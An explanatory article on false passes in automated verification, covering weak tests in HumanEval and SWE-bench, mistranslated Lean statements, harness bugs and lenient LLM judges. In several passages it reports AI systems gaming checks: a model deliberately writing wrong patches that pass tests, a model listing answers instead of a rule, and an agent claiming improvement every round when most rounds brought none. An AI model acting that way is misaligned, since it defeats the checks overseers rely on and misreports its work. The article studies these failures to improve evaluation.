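# False passes in automated verification: when a verifier accepts work that should fail

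## What are false passes and false fails, and how are they counted?

An automated verifier checks a piece of work and returns a verdict of pass or fail without human review. Programmers have used such verifiers for decades, mostly as tests that run before new code ships. Verifiers matter more now because AI systems produce code, proofs, research reports and legal memos faster than people can read them, so another program often decides what is good enough to use. A false pass is a verdict that accepts defective work, and a false fail is one that rejects sound work.

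Verifiers check work in different ways. A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the output with the results the test writer expected. An answer-matching rule extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with an answer key. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, points out that a rule that compares strings of characters may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different, though they are equal. A proof checker such as Lean mechanically checks each step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language.

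Much work fits none of these, and the usual verifier for it is an LLM judge, a language model prompted or trained to grade. The judge often works from a rubric, a list of requirements (criteria) for the task, and marks each criterion pass or fail. *Designing Efficient Verifiers for Legal Agents* (Trivedy, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2026) describes a demanding example, LAB, a benchmark of legal tasks from the legal-AI company Harvey. Many LAB tasks have more than 50 criteria, and a task passes only if every criterion does.

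Organisations use these verdicts to score systems; for example, a benchmark may publish the share of tasks that a model passed. They also use them to decide whether to release work, such as shipping code or sending a memo to a client. In training, they use them as rewards: a model produces many attempts, and an algorithm makes it more likely to repeat whatever passed. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, warns that grader errors are no longer minor academic flaws once scores are used to judge readiness for deployment or as training rewards.

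### Four outcomes and three rates

Any verdict falls into one of four cells.

| | Verifier passes it | Verifier fails it |
|---|---|---|
| **Work that should fail** | False pass (share *f*) | Correct fail (share 1 − *f*) |
| **Work that should pass** | Correct pass (share 1 − *g*) | False fail (share *g*) |

The false-pass rate *f* is the number of false passes divided by all the work that should fail. The false-fail rate *g* is the number of false fails divided by all the work that should pass. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the same two quantities as probabilities and requires *f* + *g* to be below 1. When the sum equals 1, defective work is as likely to pass as sound work, so the verdict carries no information about whether the work is sound.

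Someone who receives accepted work needs a figure that runs down a column instead. The defect share among passes is the number of false passes divided by everything the verifier passed. If *p* is the share of all work that is defective, then

defect share among passes = *pf* / (*pf* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *g*)).

Many papers report precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, which is the complement of the defect share among passes. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) shows when this figure matters. If a system keeps drawing answers until the verifier accepts one, with no limit on draws, the share of final answers that are wrong equals the defect share among passes, no matter how many wrong answers the verifier rejected first.

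### A thousand items

If a verifier with a false-pass rate (*f*) of 20% and a false-fail rate (*g*) of 5% checks 1,000 pieces of work, 100 of them defective, it catches 80 of the defective items and passes 20. It also passes 855 of the 900 sound items and wrongly fails 45. Of the 875 items it passes, 20, or 2.3%, are defective. If 400 of the 1,000 items were defective instead, the same verifier would pass 80 defective items and 570 sound ones, so 12.3% of the items it passed would be defective.

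| | 100 of 1,000 defective | 400 of 1,000 defective |
|---|---|---|
| False passes | 20 | 80 |
| Correct passes | 855 | 570 |
| False fails | 45 | 30 |
| All passes | 875 | 650 |
| Defect share among passes | 2.3% | 12.3% |
| Agreement with the truth | 93.5% | 89.0% |
| Agreement if the verifier passed everything | 90.0% | 60.0% |

Accepted work is more than five times as likely to be defective, even though the verifier has not changed. Real collections of work differ by more than this. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) uses a benchmark of 200 mathematical solutions, of which 163 are invalid. With *f* = 20% and *g* = 5%, about 48% of the solutions that passed would be wrong, compared with 1.7% in a collection where only 7.5% of the work is invalid. The share of accepted work that is defective in one collection is therefore a poor guide to the share in another,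 unless defects are about equally common in both.

The rates *f* and *g* vary less from one set of work to another, but they can still change. Cai and colleagues treat them as constants to simplify the mathematics and acknowledge that in real systems errors depend on the content of the answer. For example, if a verifier catches every crude mistake but misses the subtle ones, its *f* will rise when the people or models producing the work stop making crude mistakes.

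The share of work that passes is also a biased estimate of the share that is sound, and the direction of the bias depends on how much of the work is sound. In the batch with 100 defective items, 90% of the work is sound but 87.5% passes, so the pass rate understates quality. With 400 defective items, 60% is sound but 65% passes, so it overstates quality. The two errors cancel when the sound share is *f* / (*f* + *g*), which is 80% here. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) derives the same pattern for LLM judges, with false passes inflating the scores of weak systems and false fails depressing the scores of strong ones. A benchmark can therefore make two systems look more alike than they are, even if the verifier favours neither.

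### Names and denominators

The research literature uses other, conflicting names for these errors. Papers on training models usually treat acceptance as the positive result, so a false pass is a "false positive"; Gupta and Joshi use the term this way, as do Cai and colleagues. In bug-finding, the positive result is an alarm, so a false positive is a false alarm. The *Glossary of Software Testing Terms v3* from ASTQB, an American body that certifies software testers, therefore lists "false-pass result" as a synonym for a false negative.

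Some AI papers follow the software testers' convention and call a false fail a false positive. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on the use of language models in economic theory, calls a verifier's spurious objections false positives and the flaws it misses false negatives. In *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026), a false positive is a verdict that abandons a line of search that could still have reached a solution. The plain terms are becoming somewhat more common. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, use "false-pass rate" and define it over truly failed work only.

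The denominator causes confusion even when papers use the same names. Cai and colleagues count 168 false passes by a language-model verifier on a set of 500 mathematics problems and report a rate of 33.6%, calculated over all 500 answers. If half of those answers had been wrong, *f* would have been 67%. Gupta and Joshi repeat the 33.6% in their survey without the denominator, so a reader could easily mistake it for *f*.

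A verifier's error rate also depends on whether errors are counted per criterion or per task. Suppose an LLM judge has a false-fail rate of 5% per criterion, and a task passes only if all 50 of its criteria pass. If the errors were independent, the judge would pass flawless work only about 8% of the time, a false-fail rate of about 92% per task.

### Why agreement misleads

Agreement (or accuracy), the share of verdicts that match the truth, is a poor guide to *f*. A verifier that passes everything unread has a false-pass rate of 100%, but in the batch with 100 defective items it agrees with the truth 90% of the time. That is only 3.5 percentage points lower than a verifier that catches four defects in five.

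Real judges show a very similar pattern. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 language models to grade feedback that other models had written on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and had human experts label the feedback from six of the models. Most judges recognised over 96% of the valid feedback, but they typically recognised less than 25% of the invalid feedback, which puts *f* above 75%. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so overall accuracy stayed high and hid this failure. A judge that recognised exactly 96% of the valid feedback and 25% of the invalid feedback would agree with the experts about 91% of the time, compared with 92.5% for a judge that approved everything.

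Choosing a verifier by agreement can also lead to the wrong choice. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges on 1,000 responses, 83 of which are violations. Judge A misses 20 violations and wrongly flags 133 acceptable responses. Judge B misses 36 and wrongly flags 69. Judge B has higher agreement, 90% to 85%, but lets through nearly twice as many violations.

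Their remedy is balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates of correct verdicts, (1 − *f*) and (1 − *g*). It is 87.5% in both batches for the verifier in the 1,000-item example, and always 50% for a verifier that passes everything. Balanced accuracy is a rescaling of an older statistic, Youden's *J* = 1 − *f* − *g*. When the same verifier checks two batches, the difference between their pass shares is the true difference in quality multiplied by *J*. In the example, *J* is 0.75, so a true difference of 30 points becomes a difference of 22.5 points between the pass shares, 87.5% and 65%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure that discounts agreement due to chance, changes from 0.68 to 0.77 between the two batches even though the verifier is the same.

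Balanced accuracy is a sensible way to choose a judge for ranking models, which is what Collot and colleagues want it for. They object to reporting a pair of rates because one judge may do better on the first and another on the second, leaving no clear choice. For releasing work, though, the separate rates are useful because they show differences that balanced accuracy hides. If the two rates in the example are swapped, so that *f* = 5% and *g* = 20%, balanced accuracy is still 87.5%. But in the batch with 100 defective items, the swapped verifier passes 5 defective items instead of 20 and fails 180 sound items instead of 45. Which verifier is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

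A verifier's total error rate can hide a large gap between how often it passes incorrect work and how often it fails correct work. *Verification Mirage* (2026) studied models that check their own answers to questions about medical images, and found that the odds of a wrong verdict were 56 times higher when the answer was incorrect than when it was correct.

Even when reported separately, *f* and *g* are averages, and an average may describe almost none of the verifiers it covers. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests verifiers that language models write as executable programs. It scores them with balanced accuracy, rescaled so that a verifier that always gives the same verdict scores zero. In one set of 222 such programs, between 68 and 75, depending on the condition, failed everything they checked, whether sound or defective. Those programs produced more than 93% of all the false fails, so the typical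 program had a much lower false-fail rate than the average.

### What "should fail" presupposes

To make any of these counts, someone must know which items should fail, and that requires a standard. Gupta and Joshi give the simple case of a response that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. Passing it is correct if the standard covers only the final answer, but is a false pass if the reasoning must also be valid.

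When the standard is clear, the source of a wrong verdict is easy to identify. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant with hidden instructions to keep secret keys private and not to mention the rule. When a user asks for a key, the assistant refuses and cites the rule. One criterion requires the assistant not to quote or paraphrase its hidden instructions, and the LLM judge marks it as met because no secret was revealed. The judge checked for leaked secrets instead of quoted or paraphrased instructions, so the false pass is the judge's error.

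Other criteria have no clear correct verdict. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the criteria in their source material as ambiguous or unverifiable, including demands for the "most up-to-date" information that fixed no date or source. On legal rubrics, Trivedy and colleagues found that two of the strongest models gave the same verdict only 95.7% of the time, and they suspect that poorly specified criteria explain part of the gap. If they are right, some of the apparent verifier error in such comparisons comes from the rubric. This problem is separate from mistakes in reference labels, which are the verdicts taken as correct when testing a verifier.

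A criterion can be clear and still require the wrong thing. Gupta and Joshi call this specification error and distinguish it from verifier error, because a better judge fixes only verifier error. Specification error is also harder to detect, since the people who label work to test a verifier normally apply the same written criteria as the verifier. For example, a checklist for reviewing contracts might not require a clause that says which country's law applies. A judge could then apply the checklist with *f* = 0 and *g* = 0, and every contract it passed might still lack the clause.

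## How do tests, proof checkers and rubrics pass work that is wrong?

The contract checklist passes defective work even though every check on it is judged correctly, because nobody wrote a check for the defect. Test suites and proof checkers have the same weakness, even though they apply each check mechanically and rarely get one wrong.

### Tests that miss the defect

One task in HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 short Python problems, asks for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, show a faulty solution by ChatGPT that works essentially like this:

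```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = list(set(l1) & set(l2))
    shared.sort()
    return list(set(shared))
```

The bug is in the last line, which turns the sorted list back into a set. Python sets do not preserve order.

| Input lists | Correct output | Actual output |
|---|---|---|
| [4, 3, 2, 8] and [] | [] | [] |
| [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2] | [2, 3] | [2, 3] |
| [4, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2, 4] | [2, 3, 4] | [2, 3, 4] |
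| [6, 8, 1] and [6, 8, 1] | [1, 6, 8] | [8, 1, 6] |

The function passes the first three tests, which come from HumanEval, and fails the fourth, which Liu and colleagues added. The standard version of Python stores a set of a few small whole numbers in eight slots and picks each number's slot by its remainder after division by 8. The numbers 2, 3 and 4 therefore happen to come out in order, but 8 has remainder 0 and comes out first. None of the three original tests has an 8 in both lists.

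HumanEval had fewer than ten tests per task on average. Liu and colleagues raised that to 764 by having ChatGPT write some difficult inputs and then altering them automatically to make many more. They checked each program's output against that of a reference solution. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%. The ranking of models also changed. Phind-CodeLlama scored below ChatGPT on the old tests (71.3% vs. 73.2%) but above it on the new ones (67.1% vs. 63.4%).

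The choice of tests mattered more than their number. About 16 selected tests per task lowered GPT-4's score to 78.0%, almost as far as the full set did. But when Liu and colleagues kept only enough tests to run the same branches of the code as the full set, GPT-4 still scored 86.0%. Running a line of code on one input shows little about whether it is right on others, so high coverage (the share of the code that the tests execute) is weak evidence against false passes.

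A larger test set can also be wrong. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied MBPP, a set of basic Python tasks with about three tests each, and its extension MBPP+, with about 105. Of the solutions by a small coding model that passed the original tests, 15.3% failed the added ones. Zhang then examined 2,821 solutions that did the same, collected while training the model on the original tests, and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong (95% interval 36% to 61%). Many of the others failed because the added tests rejected correct code, used inputs that the task ruled out or required a particular convention. Counting every failure on the added tests as a false pass would have roughly doubled the number of false passes. Liu and colleagues guarded against part of this problem by rewriting HumanEval's reference solutions, after finding defects in 18 of them.

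### Weak tests in real software projects

SWE-bench applies the same idea to larger programs. It gives a model a bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects, and the model writes a patch. The patch passes if it makes the same failing tests succeed as the official fix did, and the tests that already succeeded still do. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers screen the tasks and published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

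*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a typical gap in test coverage. The plotting library seaborn mishandled missing values when fitting a curve to pairs of x and y values. The project's test covers only pairs where both values are missing, so a patch that is wrong in other cases passes.

Several audits have looked for such patches by adding tests. *UTBoost* (2025) found 36 tasks with insufficient tests. Its added tests rejected 170 of 599 previously passing patches (28.4%) in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller subset, and 92 of 584 (15.7%) in SWE-bench Verified. These percentages are the shares of re-tested passes that were defective, and they don't directly estimate *f*.

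*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes another audit, PatchDiff, of 877 passing patches from three systems. Running all the developers' existing tests, which the benchmark does not do, showed that 68 were wrong. Newly generated tests flagged 260 patches that behaved differently from the official fix. Reviewers examined 77 of the flagged patches, judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide on the other 51. Bug reports often don't specify the right behaviour for unusual inputs, so there may be no settled answer about whether some passes were false.

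Most of the missed defects are ordinary. *SWE-ABS* (2026) classified 100 patches that passed the original tests but failed its stronger ones. Of these, 47 had logic errors, 35 fixed only part of the problem, and only seven had the boundary or off-by-one errors that people usually mean by "edge cases".

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked a language model to write incorrect patches that would still pass. The model succeeded on 14 of 49 tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified (reported as 28.5%). It succeeded on the first attempt for nine of the 14, and on the rest after seeing its earlier failures. In R2E-Gym, a collection of similar tasks for training models, a wrong patch passed on 4 of the 16 tasks that gave a clear result. That 25% is a lower bound because the model had only one attempt at each task.

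Both samples are small, with standard 95% intervals of about 18% to 42% for the first and 10% to 50% for the second, and the SWE-bench tasks came from only two of the 12 projects. The figures also count tasks that at least one patch written to trick the tests can pass, so they do not measure how often an honest attempt gets a false pass. As indirect evidence on that rate, Rajan reports that across 134 published submissions, models solved the vulnerable tasks 14 percentage points more often than other tasks that engineers had rated equally difficult. Weak tests would explain the gap, but so would the vulnerable tasks being easier in ways the ratings missed.

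### Checking a stand-in

Sometimes the tests trigger the defect, but the checker examines other behaviour. Engineers test a chip design by simulating it and using a component called a scoreboard to compare its outputs with a reference model's predictions. In *Verify the Verifier*, Sanchez Villalobos, Quinn and colleagues (2026) inserted 564 bugs into four parts of OpenTitan, an open-source chip design. They found 68 that changed the design's behaviour during the tests but passed all of them, and confirmed that 41 of these violated the specification.

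One of the four parts produces timed pulses. Its scoreboard throws out pulses that do not have the predicted period. If a bug alters the timing, the scoreboard never checks the faulty pulses, and the run passes. More tests of the same kind would not help, because the scoreboard would discard their faulty pulses too.

Reasoning benchmarks have a similar weakness. Gupta and Joshi's survey includes a study of a logic benchmark in which models must give a general rule for sorting examples into groups. The checker confirms only that each example ends up in the right group, so a model can pass by listing the group of every example instead of giving a rule. One model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

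Many mathematics benchmarks check only the final answer, which can be a good stand-in for checking the reasoning. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) read 105 solutions that had reached the expected answer to school-level word problems, and found faulty reasoning in only six. Three more matched a wrong answer key. The answers to such problems are hard to guess, so a correct one is good evidence of sound reasoning. The stand-in fails in the logic benchmark because listing groups is easier than finding the rule.

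### Proofs of the wrong statement

Proof checkers remove the problem of untested inputs, because a proof covers every case. Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks each step, establishes with near certainty that a proof proves a given formal statement. But someone has to translate the original problem into that statement, and the kernel can't check whether the translation matches what they meant.

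*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes how Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved the formal version of Problem 124, posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The proof was valid, but the formal version was weaker than the question Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until the system found a trivial proof.

Translation can go wrong in several ways:

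- A problem asks for an inequality and for the cases where the two sides are equal, and the formal statement includes only the inequality.
- The assumptions contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the theorem is true and says nothing.
- Lean's conventions change the meaning. In Lean's natural numbers 2 − 3 equals 0, and dividing by zero gives 0, so a formula that looks right on paper may state something else.

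Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 published versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them with a mechanical proof that something was wrong. Neither number is an error rate, because most of the findings are warnings about risky constructions, the same problem may appear in several versions, and one benchmark, ProverBench, accounts for 208 of the 398.

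Not all of these faults produce false passes. Dropping part of the conclusion makes a theorem easier to prove, but dropping a necessary assumption can make it false, and then no proof will pass. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove as written. Two AI provers had solved none of them before the correction. Afterward, one solved three and the other solved two. In the ProofNet benchmark, repairing statements that were too weak lowered the provers' scores. A benchmark with both kinds of fault could give a plausible overall score even if many of the results on individual problems were wrong.

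The risk grows when a program does the translation into formal language. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that turns a model's answer into a formal statement and then tries to prove that statement. About 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong, even though it had proved the formal statements.

### Criteria that nobody wrote

A rubric usually lists what good work should contain, so it is better at catching omissions than harmful additions. Suppose a rubric for a patient leaflet requires the correct dose, the common side effects and advice on when to call a doctor. A leaflet could include all of these and also say, wrongly, that the medicine is safe to take with alcohol. It would pass even if the grading required work to meet every item.

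The rubric's author could add a criterion that the leaflet contain no false or dangerous statements. The rubric would then cover such errors, but the judge would have to find an error that nobody has described to it, which is much harder than checking for a stated dose. The result would depend on the judge's judgement, and language models used as judges tend to be lenient.

Few studies directly measure how often rubrics omit something important. Gupta and Joshi report indirect evidence from HealthBench, a medical benchmark, where models scored 32.0 when trained with rubrics written without a reference answer and 35.9 when the rubrics were written from a reference answer. Missing criteria could explain the difference, but so could vague or mistaken ones.

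### Faults in the harness

A harness is the program that runs the checks, reads their output and records the verdict. It can record a pass when nothing was checked. For example, a harness that records a pass whenever it finds no failed tests would do so even if the test file did not load or the run timed out before the first result. A harness that searches an LLM judge's reply for the word "fail" would also record a pass if the reply was empty or cut off before that word.

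Such faults occur in widely used benchmarks. UTBoost repaired the program that reads SWE-bench's test logs, and *Patch correctness in automated program repair* reports that this repair alone changed the verdicts on 64 patches in SWE-bench Lite and 79 in SWE-bench Verified. Lean versions before 4.20.0 had a bug that let one command report success even though the kernel had never checked the finished theorem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three published proofs by the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. The recorded passes were therefore no evidence that the statements were provable, though they may well have been.

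Unstable tests are another source of error. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had tests that could give different results for the same patch. In two of these problems, which involved Python sets, some patches left the order of the elements to chance, much as the `common` function does, so they passed on some runs and failed on others. The more attempts a system can submit, the more likely it is that one will pass by luck.

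A harness can avoid the worst of these errors by recording "no verdict" as a third outcome, separate from pass and fail. Rajan did this in the R2E-Gym audit, excluding three tasks on which the wrong patch could not be applied. Counting them as tasks where the tests rejected the wrong patch would have overstated the tests' strength.

### Checkers that reject sound work

Rules that match mathematical answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones. In *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular sets of rules on answers from four collections of problems. More than 99% of the answers that the rules accepted were correct, but the rules rejected about 14% of correct answers on average. If three-quarters of the answers were correct, *f*, the share of wrong answers accepted, would be below 3%. The rules typically rejected correct answers written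 differently from the key, such as "180 minutes" for "3 hours" or 90° for 0.5π. They rejected correct answers more often on harder problems, reaching 22% in one collection, and when the answers came from stronger models.

Tests can also reject correct work. Brown and colleagues ran the tests in CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, on solutions known to be correct. For 35 of 122 problems, at least one of these solutions failed. Some tests accepted only one output where the problem allowed several, and others used inputs that the problem ruled out.

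*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a review of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests enforced details of the official fix that the task never mentioned. For example, one test loads a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug report never names, so a correct patch that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the task did not describe; one task describes a single bug, but its tests cover three. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

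These flaws produce false fails, so the 59.4% is not evidence that SWE-bench Verified passes bad patches, although Rajan lists it as pointing in the same direction as the 28.5%. It also applies only to problems that o3 often failed, where false fails are concentrated. The roughly 82 flawed problems are about 16% of the full benchmark. OpenAI did not audit the problems that o3 solved reliably, where most false passes would be.

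### What decides the direction

Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a verifier tends towards false passes or false fails depends more on what it checks and who built it than on its type. Much of this pattern follows from how the checks combine. A program must pass every test in a suite, so each added test can only reduce the number of programs that pass. An incomplete suite therefore tends to produce false passes, as does an incomplete rubric if work must meet every criterion. Answer-matching rules tend to produce false fails when the set is incomplete, because an answer needs to match the key under only one rule and each added rule can only let more answers through.

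A check that should not be there, such as the test that requires the name `get_annotation`, makes a suite reject sound patches. Gupta and Joshi mention an answer-matching rule that produces false passes by accepting whole numbers that are off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more.

Test writers differ in which checks they leave out and which they add needlessly. Developers wrote SWE-bench's tests with a particular fix in front of them. Such tests can require details of that fix while omitting cases it already handled, which would explain how one benchmark can have many false passes and many false failures. Language models that write tests without running them make a different mistake. When Rajan had a model write extra tests to block the wrong patches, 65 of the 105 that gave a clear result failed on the official fix. One test required a function to decode text that it is meant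 to encode.

Rajan then ran each new test on a known correct solution. This check removes tests like that one, but not tests that require incidental details of the known solution. *SWE-ABS* gives an example from pytest, a testing tool, where the official fix happened to shorten some displayed text to 42 characters. The strengthened tests required the same limit, which was not in the bug report, and so rejected other correct fixes.

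## Why do language models used as judges pass too much?

An LLM judge can pass bad work even when the rubric is complete and clear, because it can misjudge whether the work meets a criterion. In most studies that report both error rates, judges accept a larger share of the bad work than they reject of the good work. The gap varies widely, and for a few judges it is reversed.

### How large the gap is

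Jain and colleagues tested judges on feedback comments about faulty student programs. Humans had labelled about 6,000 comments, some 450 of them as invalid. Most judges recognised nearly all the valid comments but missed most of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but still passed almost half of them. It also recognised only 83.8% of the valid comments, the lowest share of any judge.

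*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 newer and older models as judges of 1,019 runs in which AI agents operated websites, phones and desktop computers. Three people labelled each run, and senior reviewers settled disagreements. By these labels, 440 runs succeeded and 579 failed. Each judge read the task, the last five screenshots and the agent's full written record of its reasoning and actions.

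Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one across the judges, and about two to one among the strongest. Failed runs outnumbered successful ones, which inflates both ratios a little, so the rates are a fairer comparison. Averaged over the 27 judges, *f* was about 23% and *g* about 7%. For the most accurate judge, Claude Opus 4.8, they were 11% and 9%, which is hardly a bias. Newer models also did better than older ones on the same runs. GPT-4o passed 31% of the failed runs, while GPT-5.5 passed 12%.

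The figures for medical images are much worse. *Verification Mirage* had six small open models check their own answers, and they accepted 71% of the incorrect ones. The false-pass rate was higher than the false-fail rate in 27 of 30 combinations of model and dataset. After adjustment in a statistical model, the odds of a wrong verdict were 56 times as high for incorrect answers as for correct ones. This ratio is larger than the difference in probability, because odds are the chance of an event divided by the chance of its not happening, and so grow faster than the chance itself. The unadjusted averages, an *f* of a little over 70% and a *g* of roughly 16%, give an odds ratio of about 13, and they mean that a wrong verdict was a bit more than four times as likely when the answer was incorrect.

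Difficult work alone doesn't explain why a language-model verifier gives more false passes than false fails. On 500 mathematics answers, one such verifier gave 168 false passes and 81 false fails. Cai and colleagues ran an answer-matching rule on the same problems, and it gave no false passes and 52 false fails.

### Crediting text that is merely related

A judge can wrongly pass work if it checks only that a passage is on the right topic, without comparing it with every part of the requirement. Suppose a criterion requires a report to explain why a company's costs rose in the third quarter, and the report has a paragraph headed "Third-quarter costs" that gives the figures without explaining them. A judge that only matches the topic marks the criterion as met. The judge that passed a coding assistant for keeping a key secret, although the assistant had paraphrased its hidden instructions,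 made this kind of error.

Cai and colleagues report an extreme case in which the problem was to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100, which equals −50. The LLM judge passed a response that looked like a worked solution but gave no answer. The response rewrote the sum with different signs and contained a row of empty answer boxes.

In experiments that Gupta and Joshi survey, even a single symbol or a stock phrase that opens a line of reasoning raised the average false-pass rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. Judges show the same weakness when they check citations. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) points to work by Qian and colleagues in which judges accepted claims that the cited passage did not support.

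Judges can pass longer work because it is well presented, even when it lacks substance. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running judges on contracts and code. The judges gave too much credit for clear names, tidy structure and helpful comments, and too little weight to defects that a reader finds only by working out what the code will do when it runs. This is one engineer's field report, and it is more useful as an example of the problem than as a measurement of it. Its evidence of leniency comes from 54 code directories. Senior engineers scored only 15 of them, and a model tuned to match their scores labelled the rest.

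### Relying on the author's own account

A judge can pass a failed run if it gives more weight to the agent's claim of success than to the evidence in the record. For example, an agent asked to send an invoice may end its record by saying it sent the invoice, while the last screenshot shows an unsent draft.

In OSReward, two-thirds of the judges' errors were acceptances of unfinished tasks. Sun and colleagues think the main reason is that the judges rely more on the agent's written record than on the screenshots. They changed the judges' input one part at a time. Using different screenshots changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point and altered 5–7% of verdicts, no more than running the same judge twice with some randomness. Removing the written record lowered accuracy by 7.2 points and altered 22.7% of verdicts.

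The experiment shows that the verdicts depend far more on the text than on the choice of screenshots, but not that the agent's claims cause the false passes. Accuracy fell without the text, so the text helped the judges more often than it misled them. Most of that help seems to come from the list of actions, because removing only the agent's reasoning lowered accuracy by just 1.8 points. A direct test would give judges the same failed run with and without the closing claim of success.

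Sometimes a judge has almost nothing to assess except an account from whoever did the work. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) had an agent make repeated changes toward an open-ended goal. They used simulated users, which the agent could not access, to measure whether each change helped. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but 56% of the rounds brought no improvement or made things worse.

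In a small pilot, a strong LLM judge read the full output, the changes and its own earlier verdicts. Even so, 44% of the rounds it accepted had made things worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. Such large errors in both directions suggest that the problem was more a lack of information than leniency. On a second task in the pilot, where the output showed whether the agent had succeeded, the false acceptances disappeared. Together, these results suggest that using a better judge can't make up for missing evidence.

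### Judging work the judge could not do

For many tasks, checking an answer means solving the same problem the author had to solve. Checking is often easier than that, as with an equation, where anyone can substitute a proposed solution back in even if finding it took pages of work. But to check whether a scan shows a fracture on the left side, a judge must find the fracture itself. A judge that can't do that can only assess whether the answer sounds plausible, and wrong answers from a capable model usually sound plausible.

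*Verification Mirage* offers some evidence that the judges were passing answers without checking them against specific details in the image. When the researchers replaced the image with the most similar one from the same dataset, 66% of the false passes and 70% of the correct passes survived. More of the passes should have changed if the judges had been checking those details. The test is imperfect, since a similar image may show the same condition.

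*Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of solutions to very difficult mathematics problems, shows that a judge can pass too much when the work is too hard for it to check. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of three judges compared in detail, marked the great majority of steps "Correct", whichever model had written them. Such a judge will accept nearly all sound work, so its *g* looks excellent.

Judges find wrong answers harder to catch when a stronger model wrote them. *Variation in Verification* (2025) compared many pairings of models across three kinds of task. As the model writing the answers became stronger, judges recognised more of its correct answers but caught a much smaller share of its wrong ones. Stronger models' answers contained fewer visible errors, such as self-contradictions. In *Hard2Verify*, all three judges also caught the weakest model's errors most easily.

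Upgrading the model that produces the work can reduce false passes less than expected, because the new model's mistakes may be harder for the judge to catch. Suppose the old model gets 400 of 1,000 answers wrong and the judge passes 30% of those, or 120. The new model gets only 200 wrong, but its mistakes are subtler and the judge passes 60% of them, which is also 120.

### Sharing the author's blind spots

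A judge may also miss an error because it would have made the same one. *Verification Mirage* tested this by having each of the six models judge wrong answers from all six, with the source of each answer hidden. Each model's odds of accepting an error were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the error was its own. These figures account for some models being more lenient overall and some errors being easier to accept.

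The models also preferred their own correct answers, so simple favouritism could produce the same result. In a test with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, the preference was about 7 percentage points stronger for incorrect ones (95% interval 2 to 12). This difference varied widely between models, and for two of the six the preference was no stronger for incorrect answers.

A second experiment gives more direct evidence of shared blind spots. The researchers hid the wrong answer and had the model solve the problem from scratch. In 79% of cases, it made the same error or a compatible one. A judge that solves the problem itself and compares results will then find that the answers agree. Such a judge accepted about 90% of the wrong answers, more than a judge that assessed the answer directly.

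Using a different model as the judge helps only if it makes different errors. The 14 models in the student-program study came from several companies, but they all missed the same invalid comments about a quarter of the time, and only 2% of the invalid comments were caught by all 14. A majority vote therefore caught only 19.2% of them.

Jain and colleagues did better with a "minority veto", which fails a comment if at least four of the 14 judges reject it. This caught 30.9% of the invalid comments and still passed 95.5% of the valid ones. But about 69% of the invalid comments still passed, because no panel can catch an error that all its judges miss, whatever voting rule it uses.

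Their other remedy leaves the false passes in place and corrects the statistics. If a share *s* of a model's feedback is valid, a judge with rates *f* and *g* will pass

*s*(1 − *g*) + (1 − *s*)*f*

of it. The 14 models each judged feedback from all 14, which gave 196 observed pass shares from which to estimate 42 unknowns: a value of *s* for each author, and *f* and *g* for each judge. Human labels for some of the authors tie the estimates to the truth. Without any labels, the estimates of *s* were off by as much as 15.8 percentage points. With labels for five authors, the error for the sixth averaged 1.2 points.

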